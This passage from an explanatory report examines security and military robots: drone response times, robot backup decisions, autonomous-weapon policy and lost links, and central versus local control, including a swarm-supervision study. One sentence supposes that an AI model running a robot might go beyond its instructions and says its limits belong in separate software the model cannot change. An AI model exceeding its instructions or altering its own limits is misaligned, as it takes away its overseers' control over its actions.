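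Chula Vista's best-known figure, an average arrival time of 97 seconds, covers only calls where the drone arrived before the patrol car, so it leaves out nearly a third of the flights, including the slow ones. According to Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025), drones take four to five minutes on average and officers take six to nine. For Priority 1 calls in 2024, Government Technology reports about three and a half minutes for the drone and nearly eight for patrol. A drone therefore arrives perhaps two to four minutes sooner than an officer, which is fairly close to the gain of about two minutes in the Philadelphia and Montgomery County trial, which assigned drones to calls at random.

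The police also credit Chula Vista's drones with a role in 4,138 arrests. Officers would have made some of these without a drone, and the count doesn't show how many.

### How much patrol time drones save

When a drone closes a call, no officer has to attend. The pilot might see, for example, that two crashed cars have already driven away. In Police1's *Dallas police, fire departments partner on new emergency drone program* (2026), the Dallas police chief said that one drone cleared three waiting calls in an hour during training. In St. Louis, a police spokesman told Kull and Renaud, in *Staffing a top concern for St. Louis Metro PD*, that the force lacked the people to handle its Priority 2 calls. St. Louis later bought two drones, and the same spokesman said they might take some calls in place of an officer, according to Fernández.

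Chula Vista's drones have closed 4,629 calls since 2018, or fewer than two a day. If each call would have taken one officer half an hour, the drones have saved less than an hour of patrol time a day on average. The saving is probably greater now that the programme is larger, and twice as great for calls that need two officers. But the drones also need pilots, and Cincinnati, which was about 140 officers short, moved officers from patrol to fly them, according to Police1.

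If an officer flying drones closed one call in five without a patrol car, and each closed call saved half an hour, the officer would need to handle 80 calls in an eight-hour shift to save as much time as the shift takes. Dallas, with eight drones, handled a little over 2,000 incidents in its first months, or a few dozen a day for the whole city. On these numbers, the benefit of drones is mainly earlier and better information rather than saved officer time, unless civilians fly them or each pilot can handle several.

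Fresno's police say that a trained pilot can operate more than one drone at once, but they give no figures on how often this happens or how well it works. Denver had two pilots for two drones. A pilot can probably let one drone fly itself to the next call while watching the scene through another. Watching two scenes at once is much harder. The pilot in Dallas, for example, had to notice what was in a man's hand and describe it over the radio. If two such calls arrived together, one would have to wait in the same kind of queue as a patrol robot's request.

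A police drone could follow the thief's van out of the gate, which the depot's patrol robot can't do. Flying at 40 miles an hour from a dock two miles away, it would arrive in three minutes. But the police decide where their drones go. Dallas's pilots fly to nearly every vehicle collision in range and use their judgement about other incidents, so the operator still has to make a convincing call.

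### Backup from a second robot

If no person or drone is coming, the depot may still have a second robot. It can read the van's number plate from the far side or take over if the thief breaks the first robot, but it has to leave its own post to do so.

Suppose the depot has three robots, each patrolling one of three zones in a row: the fence, the lorry yard and the warehouse. The centres of neighbouring zones are 180 metres apart, which takes a robot two minutes at 1.5 metres per second. The fence robot reports the thief, and the operator takes 30 seconds to decide whom to send. The yard robot can reach the fence two and a half minutes after the report and the warehouse robot after four and a half, both before the thief leaves at six minutes.

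Say that each minute of extra video is worth 2 points, and that a sent robot leaves its zone for ten minutes. During that time, there is a 1% chance that a second thief enters a given zone. A theft that no robot sees costs 100 points in the yard and 500 in the warehouse. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Decision | Value of the extra video | Expected loss at the empty post | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
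| Send nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send the yard robot | 3.5 × 2 = 7 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 6 |
| Send the warehouse robot | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 0.01 × 500 = 5 | −2 |
| Send the yard robot and move the warehouse robot to the yard | 7 | 5 for the warehouse + 0.2 for the yard | 1.8 |

The operator should send the yard robot, even though this leaves the yard without one. Shifting every robot along by one zone would leave the most valuable zone unguarded. Shifting would be slightly better if fixed cameras covered the warehouse.

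The answer changes if the man at the fence is a decoy. If the chance of a second thief in the yard rises above about 6% while the chance of one in the warehouse stays at 1%, the depot does better to move the warehouse robot to the yard as well. Above 10%, it should send no robot to the fence. A robot can't easily tell a decoy from a lone thief, so a sensible rule is to send at most one robot to the fence and bring it back as soon as it has the pictures it needs.

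Either an operator or the control-room software can make the choice. An operator can consider information the software doesn't have, such as a valuable delivery that evening, but may be busy. The software can choose in a fraction of a second if the depot has ranked its zones beforehand. The robots shouldn't choose independently, because the yard robot and the warehouse robot might both set off and leave two zones empty.

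A second robot may also be charging, under repair or already helping elsewhere. A drone like those in Dublin can watch a scene for about 20 minutes. If it then needs 40 minutes to recharge, continuous coverage takes three drones in rotation, which is as many as Fresno has for the whole city. The Chula Vista Police Department has described plans to keep a drone over a critical incident continuously. In St. Cloud, Florida, a second drone nearly three miles from the first covers places that the first can't reach, according to *‘No-brainer’: Fla. city launches DFR program ahead of expansions* (Reyes, 2025). If either drone is out of service, part of the city has no drone coverage.

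### What an unarmed robot can still do

Even when the robot at the fence has no backup except the operator's voice, a spoken warning sometimes drives a thief away, as it did in Atlanta. If he ignores it, the robot should keep its distance and go on recording, because getting close could leave the robot too damaged to record, and a heavy robot could injure him. The depot still loses its goods, but video of the number plate gives the police a lead the next morning.

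The robot can do more for a victim. If a driver collapses in the lorry yard at night, it can connect him, or anyone with him, to the operator, who can add an ambulance dispatcher to the call to explain first aid. The robot can shine a light so that the ambulance crew finds him, and the operator can tell the crew which gate is open. An exact location alone can make a large difference. In October 2023, callers gave the wrong location for a burning car beside a freeway near Chula Vista. The drone's operator found it and guided officers there, and they pulled the driver out moments before flames engulfed the car, according to the Chula Vista Police Department.

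An objection to putting such robots in public places is that people may rely on help that isn't coming. In Huntington Park, a witness to a fight spent time pressing the button on a robot marked "POLICE", but the button did not reach the police. Without the robot, she would probably have phoned them immediately. Other bystanders may also do less if they assume the robot has already reported what they can see.

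Defenders can reply that a witness and a voice link are better than nothing. That is true for someone who has no phone or can't reach it. For someone who has one, the robot has to be better than the phone. In 2023, Oakland took 55 seconds on average to answer a 911 call. Suppose a robot's button connects to the same dispatchers through a line that they answer in 15 seconds, when it works. When it doesn't, the person gives up after two minutes and then phones 911, so reaching a dispatcher takes 175 seconds. If p is the probability that someone answers the button, the button is faster on average when

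15p + 175(1 − p) < 55,

which means that p must be above 75%. A button that works two times in three does more harm than good to people with phones. If it connects to a private operator who then has to call 911 like anyone else, it takes at least 15 + 55 = 70 seconds and is never the faster way to reach the police.

The reply holds for some people but not others, and the owner can do a lot to reduce the number it fails. The robot can tell people to call 911 themselves while its own call is ringing, and it can say whether anyone has agreed to come. Oakland's auditor recommended something similar for human call takers, after watching callers get upset because they didn't know when the police would arrive. "I am recording, but nobody is on the way yet" is unpleasant to hear, but it lets a person decide to run, shout or knock on a door.

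Owners can also come to rely on help that won't come. Seattle's alarm customers had paid for a service that depended on a police response, and the police changed the terms of that response in less than a month. A depot that dismisses its night guard because it has bought a robot takes the same risk. It should first ask the local police what priority they would give a call from the robot's operator, and how long they took to respond to such calls between midnight and 6 a.m. last year.

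## The use of force when the link is down

Suppose an armed robot guards the edge of a military base, and its command link fails just as a man climbs the outer fence. If the robot needs an operator's approval to fire, an attacker with a jammer can stop every such robot on the base from firing. If it can fire without approval, no human checks whether the man is a saboteur or a drunk soldier before it does.

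Mistakes by an armed robot can also do far more harm than mistakes by an unarmed one. For every real intruder, the depot could tolerate about 20 false alarms, but a sentry gun with the same error rate that fired at everything it flagged would shoot at about 20 harmless people, animals or objects.

A person can avoid part of the dilemma by approving a target before the link fails. The weapon then acts on an earlier human decision, and much of the argument is about how long that approval should remain valid.

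### How the Pentagon classifies armed robots

In 2012, the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced that policy. The new directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons but not unarmed machines, so it does not apply to an ordinary patrol robot, even on a military base.

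*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | Who selects the target | What a lost link takes away |
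|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | The chance to select another target or call off the attack |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | The operator's power to stop it |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Little, since it needs no operator after activation |

A semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, rank them, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as an operator has selected what it attacks. The operator may select a group, but it must be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks. A weapon instructed to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

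These categories describe a weapon's design. A supervised gun doesn't change category when its link fails, although nobody is then supervising it.

Supervised weapons can be easier to get approved. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the armed forces use it. Supervised weapons can skip this review if they defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against equipment, such as a swarm of incoming drones. The 2023 version of the policy extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The exemption also covers networked weapons located away from the base they protect, which people can supervise only over a link.

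Giving an armed patrol robot a gun that shoots down drones would therefore not require the senior review. A gun that picked out people by itself would require it, but the directive doesn't forbid such a gun.

### The missing clause on lost communications

The Department of Defense's old policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected if its communications became degraded or failed.

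The 2023 version omits the 2012 policy's rule on lost communications. The omission may matter less than it seems to, because a semi-autonomous weapon by definition attacks only what an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. Such a weapon is also exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which its designers intend it to act autonomously. A robot that began choosing its own targets whenever the link failed would have such a mode and need the review. The 2012 policy also allowed a weapon that broke the rule to go to senior officials for approval.

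The old clause gave engineers an obvious test, which was to cut the link and see whether the weapon picked a new target. The current definition depends on what the designers intend, which is harder to test. The directive still lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. But it adds that this doesn't mean minimizing the risk by never attacking anything.

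### When a weapon must stop or ask

Both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that their commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a particular lorry inside a five-kilometre square, until 14:20. The drone's link fails at 14:10, and at 14:15 the drone finds the lorry inside the square. This duty doesn't stop it from attacking, because it can still finish within the limits. After 14:20, or if the lorry has left the square, the drone has to end the attack or obtain an operator's input, and without a link it can only end the attack.

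A small change of wording supports this reading. The 2012 policy required the weapon to "seek" input, so a lawyer might have argued that asking was enough, even if no one answered. The current policy requires it to "obtain" input, so an unanswered request does not meet the requirement.

The duty has a large gap, though, because a failed link alone doesn't trigger it. It takes effect when the weapon would exceed its operator's limits. If the commander sets a limit of six hours, the weapon may spend nearly six hours out of contact and still attack. The glossary also doesn't define "engagement", the directive's term for an attack, so it is unclear whether a drone that is only following the lorry at 14:20 has begun one.

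Ending an attack can also cause harm, because a drone with a warhead has to come down somewhere. A sentry gun can just hold its fire, so the duty to end an attack is much easier to meet with a robot guard than with a weapon in flight.

### Does a person have to approve every shot?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. Many people, including some in the US military, believe that the policy requires a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, "simply wrong" for telling reporters in 2021 that existing policy required a person within the decision cycle to authorise the engagement.

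Human Rights Watch objects that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. It also criticises the provision that lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In that review, officials check, among other things, that a weapon will stop or ask. A waiver doesn't remove the general duty to stop or ask, but a weapon could reach the battlefield before those officials had checked that it does. As of 2019, no weapon had needed the review, according to a department spokesman.

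Official statements in 2026 have not made the position much clearer. In April, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The two statements are compatible if the official meant current practice and the doctrine describes the future. Neither covers a weapon that has lost contact with the person supervising it.

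Even when the link works, an AI system may not be continuously monitored. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

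Congress may write its own rules. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require weapons to allow supervision, give people a way to intervene or end an attack, and include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific, and the Senate text may not become law. The Senate rules would help while the network works, but nobody can take manual control of a distant weapon once the link is down. A law meant to cover that case would have to state what the weapon does by itself, as the 2012 clause did.

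Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with the opposite worry, that a hurried update would shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to use their judgement. If testing were shortened, tests of lost-link behaviour would probably be among the first to be cut, because finding out how a weapon acts under jamming takes time and a place where the armed forces are allowed to jam signals.

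### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

The lack of a communications link can also lead to a wrongful killing even when people fully control the weapon. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery, a ground unit that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry published its findings in 2004.

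The way the Tornado was flying had led the Patriot's software to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had this picture.

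A good link might not have been enough, because a lot else had gone wrong:

- The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and covered more than the missiles Iraq was thought to have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment was not working, probably because of a power failure that gave its crew no warning.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification mode that could have served as a check.
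- The crew's training had prepared them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The board listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, meaning that the unit was working apart from its headquarters. Because a person decided to fire, the accident reveals little about weapons that choose their own targets. It is good evidence that a human check is only as useful as the information the human has. An operator who gets a robot's alert without video is in a similar position to that crew, and a one-minute deadline makes the position worse.

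### South Korea's SGR-A1

The SGR-A1 is a fixed sentry gun that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. It has cameras, a machine gun and a loudspeaker through which it can demand a password.

Accounts conflict on whether the Samsung gun could fire without a human decision. In 2007, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* quoted a Samsung engineer as saying that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but the same article reported that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself. In 2010, a company spokesman told the US military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the robots could watch automatically but could not fire automatically at what they detected.

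Both accounts may be true. The company could have built the automatic mode into an early model and removed it later, or the army could have kept it switched off. An observer at the border couldn't tell by looking at the gun, because the difference may be a single software setting. Whether the gun counts as autonomous also depends on the definition, and Just Security, a law and policy forum, points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. Under Directive 3000.09, a gun with both modes would count as autonomous even if its owner never used the automatic one.

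Identifying infiltrators can be hard for a sentry gun even on the Korean border, where hardly anyone has a good reason to be. North Korean soldiers sometimes cross to defect, and a defector walking south at night looks much like an infiltrator. Letting a sentry gun fire without approval is also harder to justify than letting a drone do so, because the gun stays in one place, where the army can connect it by buried cable and post soldiers within reach.

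### Drones that finish an attack in Ukraine

Some drones in Ukraine can finish an attack on a marked target after jamming cuts the link. Under the directive, such a drone is semi-autonomous, much like a missile that locks on before launch. A person chose the target, but nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target or the software starts following the wrong vehicle.

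It is hard to find out how common such attacks are. *Defining Autonomy* says that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, and that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. But it gives no count of drones that hit a target after losing their link. A typical strike with a small piloted drone still takes three to six people, which suggests direct human control remains the norm.

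Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so even a small share finishing their attacks alone would be a large number. A hypothetical 1% of 300,000 would be 3,000 a month. Crews cannot easily keep a reliable count, because the video stops when the link does. Unless a second drone is watching, they may not know whether the software hit the target, hit something else or crashed.

Drones that also choose their targets seem to be much rarer. According to the same paper, nobody has fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission by itself, and Russia's V2U has come closest. But a few pages later it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first claim is probably safer, since makers and armies both have reasons to exaggerate what their software can do.

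### Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to the police, and as of 2023 the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement, according to Human Rights Watch. Police robots that have used force, or might, have so far been remotely controlled.

In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas, Texas, killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was probably the first time US police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. Police chief David Brown approved the plan and officers drove the robot, so people made every decision.

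This arrangement covers approval but not the loss of the link. If the robot had lost contact halfway, it would presumably have stopped in a corridor with a bomb on its arm, and officers would have had to wait, send another machine or go near it themselves. Before using a robot like this, a police force needs a detonator that a stray or delayed signal cannot set off, and a plan for recovering the charge.

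San Francisco tried to write such decisions into policy. On 29 November 2022, its Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. Only a few of the most senior officers could authorize this. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might fit them with explosives. After protests, the board voted on 6 December to prohibit lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

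Requiring a senior officer's approval makes a hasty killing less likely, but it adds a second communication link that can fail. The robot's operator may have clear video while the chief's phone is off. San Francisco's original policy limited the number of people who could give approval, so the cautious reading is that the robot may not kill if none of them answers. Officers at the scene would still have their own weapons and their ordinary legal authority to defend someone.

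### Drones against school shooters

Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, offers schools small drones that are kept in boxes inside the building. When staff raise the alarm, pilots at a remote centre fly the drones to the attacker, distract him with noise and light, and can ram him or spray him with an irritant. Florida has funded a trial in several school districts. In 2022, the weapons maker Axon announced plans for school drones armed with Tasers, but paused the project after most of its ethics board resigned.

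A remote pilot is in the loop for every use of force, so the drone cannot mistake a pupil for the gunman and spray her by itself. The pilot can still make that mistake, because he sees the corridor through a shaking camera and a plain-clothes officer with a pistol may look like the attacker. A district's contract should therefore state whether the pilot may decide alone or needs permission from the police, and how he learns that officers have entered the building. The company advertises a response within about 15 seconds, which leaves no time to phone and find out who is in charge.

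If the link drops, the pilot cannot aim, so the drone should stop using force at once. Landing is better than hovering at head height in a corridor full of running children, though even a landed drone could trip someone. Losing the drone would be serious, but the school would still have other protection if it locks its doors and calls the police exactly as it would without drones. Phone calls from the building could congest the link, so the district could reserve a separate network for the drones and test it with the building full.

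### The case for autonomy under jamming

Armed forces and companies that want more autonomy mainly cite jamming. *Defining Autonomy* calls the link the shared weakness of today's drones and ground robots, most of which become useless when electronic warfare or terrain cuts it. If an army's robots need constant approval, one good jammer can disable them all. A person also cannot approve each shot against dozens of incoming drones in a few seconds. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some US leaders think the country may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

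Critics can accept that jamming is a reason to let robots navigate, return home and perhaps finish an approved attack without a link, but still object to letting them select people, which none of those tasks requires. Shooting down a drone by mistake costs money, but shooting a person by mistake can't be undone, so the need for speed against equipment doesn't justify the same speed against a person at a fence. Even Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for defence against incoming equipment may be legitimate.

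Defenders of autonomy would answer that equipment and people are hard to separate in war, since most vehicles have someone inside. This is a problem for attacks on lorries and tanks, but much less of one for a guard robot, which mostly meets people on foot.

### The case for limits and bans

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees much of the law of war, recommended new binding rules in 2021. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and require human supervisors who can switch them off in time. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign want similar rules, and would also ban weapons that by their nature work without meaningful human control.

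Error rates are only part of their argument. Soldiers have to spare anyone who is wounded or surrendering, and recognising surrender requires judging a person's behaviour. If a machine kills someone unlawfully, it may also be hard to hold anybody responsible, particularly if the link was down and the operator didn't know.

The most serious objection to such a ban is that it would be nearly impossible to verify. As the SGR-A1 shows, a change of settings can let a gun that needed human approval fire on its own. States that obeyed the ban would therefore give up an advantage to states that cheated. Opponents add that the Tornado was shot down despite human control.

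A ban would be hard to verify, and that is a weakness, but laws of war have often worked without inspectors by changing what armies buy, train for and admit to. The Tornado shootdown is weaker evidence against a ban, because the crew relied on a faulty classification, and a machine that fired on the same classification without asking a human would also have destroyed the aircraft.

### Approving the target in advance

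Some people take a middle position and would let a weapon continue without a link if a person has approved the target and set limits on place and time. The directive's requirement to stop or ask works roughly this way. This approach keeps a human decision behind each attack and makes jamming less useful to the enemy.

An approval becomes less reliable with time, however. Suppose there is a 2% chance each minute (an invented figure) that a bystander comes close to the approved lorry. The chance that someone has done so is about 10% after 5 minutes, 45% after 30 minutes and 70% after an hour, although some bystanders will have left again. A weapon with a ten-minute limit and one with a six-hour limit may both act on an approved target, but the second approval is worth very little by the end. Supporters can answer that the limits should be short, which works if the law or the commander actually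 keeps them short.

Advance approval is harder to apply to a sentry robot than to an attacking weapon. An attacking force often knows its target beforehand, but a sentry robot waits for someone it has never seen, so nobody can select that person before the link fails. The commander could approve "anyone inside the fence after midnight", but this is a class of people, just as "any tank of this model" is a class of tanks. The robot would still be choosing the particular target itself.

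For armed security robots, the middle position therefore helps only if the operator has selected an intruder before the link drops. Even then, the intruder may stop, raise his hands or turn out to be a drunk soldier, and a guard would have to notice. It is better for a sentry robot to hold its fire when the link is down and continue to watch and warn. An attacker can then stop it from firing by jamming the link, so the base needs soldiers close enough to respond, as it would with an unarmed robot.

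### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023, they told a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

The group held its 2026 sessions in March and around the start of September. It could not create a binding rule, because it only makes recommendations to the treaty's members. Those members decide by consensus, so one state can block a result. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in 2026, and even if the review conference succeeded, states would still have to ratify the text.

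Support for new rules is broad but doesn't include some of the states whose consent matters most. By 2023, more than 70 countries considered a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions necessary and urgent, according to Human Rights Watch. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, and Russia was one of three that voted against it. The United States had long opposed negotiating new law and preferred voluntary commitments. Willing states could negotiate a treaty outside the Geneva talks, as they did for landmines, but it would bind only those that joined. It might also leave out police robots, since the Geneva treaty deals with armed conflict.

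## Dividing decisions between the robot and the control room

Even if a security robot is unarmed, its owner has to decide what it may do without asking. The depot's robot makes hundreds of small decisions a night, from how to get round a puddle to whether to warn a man by the fence. The owner can leave all of them to the control room, leave all of them to the robot, or let the robot act within limits and refer everything else to the control room.

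### Three ways to divide the decisions

In a central design, the robot makes few decisions itself. It sends its video to the control room, where people or computers tell it where to drive and what to say. They can compare the pictures from every robot on the site and apply the same rules everywhere. If contractors are working late, one central entry keeps all the robots from challenging them. But a failure in the control room stops every robot. The MDARS warehouse robots, which relied on a central computer for every route, were close to this design.

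In a local design, the robot decides everything itself. It reacts in a fraction of a second, keeps working when the link fails and takes up no operator's time. However, it can rely only on its own sensors, and nobody corrects its mistakes. A flaw in the software also affects every robot of that model. A burglar who discovers that the robots ignore people in high-visibility vests can use the trick at many sites, and the owners may not notice the thefts until they count their stock.

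In the earlier example, 40 robots send 120 requests an hour to a control room with three operators. Suppose the robots settled these requests alone and were wrong five percentage points more often than the operators (an invented figure). They would make six extra mistakes an hour, or 48 in an eight-hour night. A central design would avoid those mistakes, but every central outage would put all 40 robots out of action. Ten hours of outages a year would mean 400 lost robot-hours, about 0.1% of the total. That tradeoff seems worthwhile unless a thief causes an outage or waits for one.

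A mixed design lets the robot make the decisions it handles nearly as well as an operator. If these account for 80 of the 120 requests and the robot is only one percentage point worse at them, it makes less than one extra mistake an hour, and the operators answer 40 requests instead of 120. The robot can also still do most of its work when the link fails.

The drawback is that someone has to write the limits, and they typically fail in situations that person did not foresee. Waymo's cautious checks at junctions where the traffic lights were out worked until a blackout meant that too many cars sent requests at once. A badly chosen limit affects every robot that has it, but only in the situations it covers.

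Vague limits can leave an incident unattended. If the robot is told to "deal with minor incidents", the operator may think it is handling a man at the fence while it waits for the operator. A limit should use things the robot can measure and a supervisor can check afterwards, such as "speak to a stranger at most twice, from at least five metres away, and only inside the fence".

The limits also have to constrain the robot's own software. If the robot runs on an AI model that might go beyond its instructions, the limits should be in separate, simple software that the model cannot change.

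### How often full help arrives

How much the robot needs to do alone depends on how often help reaches it. Full help takes a working link, an operator who answers in time and a responder who is free to go. Say that the link is up 99% of the time, operators answer in time in 95% of cases and a responder is free in 70%. (These figures are invented too.) If the three are independent, the chances multiply:

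full help = 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 66%

Of 100 requests, about 66 bring full help. In another 28, the operator answers but nobody is free to go. In the remaining 6, the robot gets no answer in time.

A security firm might try to improve this with a second control room that takes over when the first doesn't answer. If the second room answers as often as the first and fails independently of it, the chance that at least one answers rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%. Full help rises only to about 69%, so the second team of operators gains the firm three more requests in a hundred. Even a perfect link and perfect operators could not raise the figure above 70%, because a responder is free only 70% of the time.

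A second guard who is also free 70% of the time, independently of the first, would raise the chance of full help to about 86%. Adding a guard is therefore far more useful here than adding operators. At a site where guards are always nearby but operators answer only half the time, adding operators would help more, so the owner has to measure all three parts before paying to improve any of them.

### When one event breaks every part

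These sums assume that the link, the operators and the responders fail independently. If they do, all three would be unavailable together for 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015% of the time, or 79 minutes a year. A single five-hour power cut that disabled all three would last nearly four times that long.

Such a power cut could shut down the site's Wi-Fi, cause every robot in the district to send operators questions about unlit lamps and gates without power at the same time, and keep guards and police busy with alarms and traffic. The table compares what different remedies achieve, assuming that during the cut the link works half the time, operators answer in time in 20% of cases, and a responder is free in 10%.

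| Remedy | Full help on an ordinary night | Full help during the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 1% |
| Backup power that keeps the link at 99% | 66% | 2% |
| Second control room in another city, unaffected by the cut | 69% | 5% |
| Guard on site who is free 95% of the time | 89% | 10% |
| All three | 94% | 90% |

During the power cut, no single remedy raises full help above 10%, because each leaves two other parts failing. Together the remedies nearly solve the problem, but a buyer who tests each one separately could conclude that none is worth the money.

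With a guard on site, the chain can also be shorter. If the robot can sound a siren that the guard hears, it can call for help without the link or the operator, and the guard is free to respond in 95% of cases even during the cut. But the siren also brings the guard out for false alarms, since no operator filters them. The depot could reserve the siren for times when the link is down or nobody has answered.

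Other shared causes of failure are harder to spot than a power cut. Two control rooms in different cities may use the same cloud service or mobile network, install the same software update, or have all their staff change shift at 6 a.m. Listing who supplies the power, network, software and staff for each part of the chain can help find these causes, because any supplier listed twice is worth checking.

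### One commander and about a hundred robots

Some of the best evidence on a mixed design comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams sent small drones and ground robots into mock towns at army training sites to look for hidden targets and threats. At the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm. The team divided the decisions as follows:

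1. Before the mission, people write a plan with several phases.
2. The commander, who wears a virtual-reality headset and sees a model of the town, starts each phase or picks an extra task, such as surveying a building.
3. A central computer chooses suitable vehicles near the place, unless the commander names particular ones.
4. Each vehicle plans its own route and tries to free itself if another vehicle blocks it. A drone that has finished flies back to the launch area by itself, while a ground robot waits where it is for a new task.

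Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it, according to Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm of 100 robots, study finds*. The task therefore includes the vehicles' limits, and the commander steps in mainly to change the task or clear a jam.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software estimated the workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) exceeded the overload threshold. On the busiest day, when a crowd of official visitors came, one commander was in charge of 91 real vehicles. During the visit, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with under 5% afterwards. The commander reported high stress in front of the visitors, and because stress raises the heart rate, it may have inflated the workload estimates.

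The commander's workload depended less on the number of robots than on how much the commander had to do for each. It tended to rise when a commander picked individual vehicles or sorted out blockages. One commander felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. It could assign either real or simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. Sharing decisions with software saves work only while the operator can rely on the software's choices.

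The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened while the mobile network was failing, just after the team had restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and had little to do with the size of the swarm. Restarting the network meant restarting every vehicle and the central computer too. A staffing calculation based on a normal night would miss this work, because the operator of a failing system has to help repair it and explain the failure to colleagues.

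Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots, but the result needs some qualification. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system. On the main test days the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles ready, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from an older model, although watching the swarm was probably a large part of the job. The commander also had help from other people, who changed the batteries and watched for accidents.

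The exercise also left out questions that arise in security work. Printed tags identified what was hostile, harmless or a clue, so the vehicles never had to determine whether a stranger was an employee on a cigarette break. OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can assign tasks to many robots that navigate on their own, but weak evidence about how many questions about people that person could answer.

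The programme's other team, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman, controlled more vehicles. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. These vehicles formed a mesh network and could communicate directly with each other. In the first team's system, two neighbouring drones could exchange positions only if both were connected to the central access point. In built-up areas one of them often wasn't, which raised the risk of a collision. Taranta and colleagues were describing a rival's system, but they took this point from the rival team's own paper. The collision risk is a good reason to keep collision avoidance on the robots, even if the control room decides everything else.

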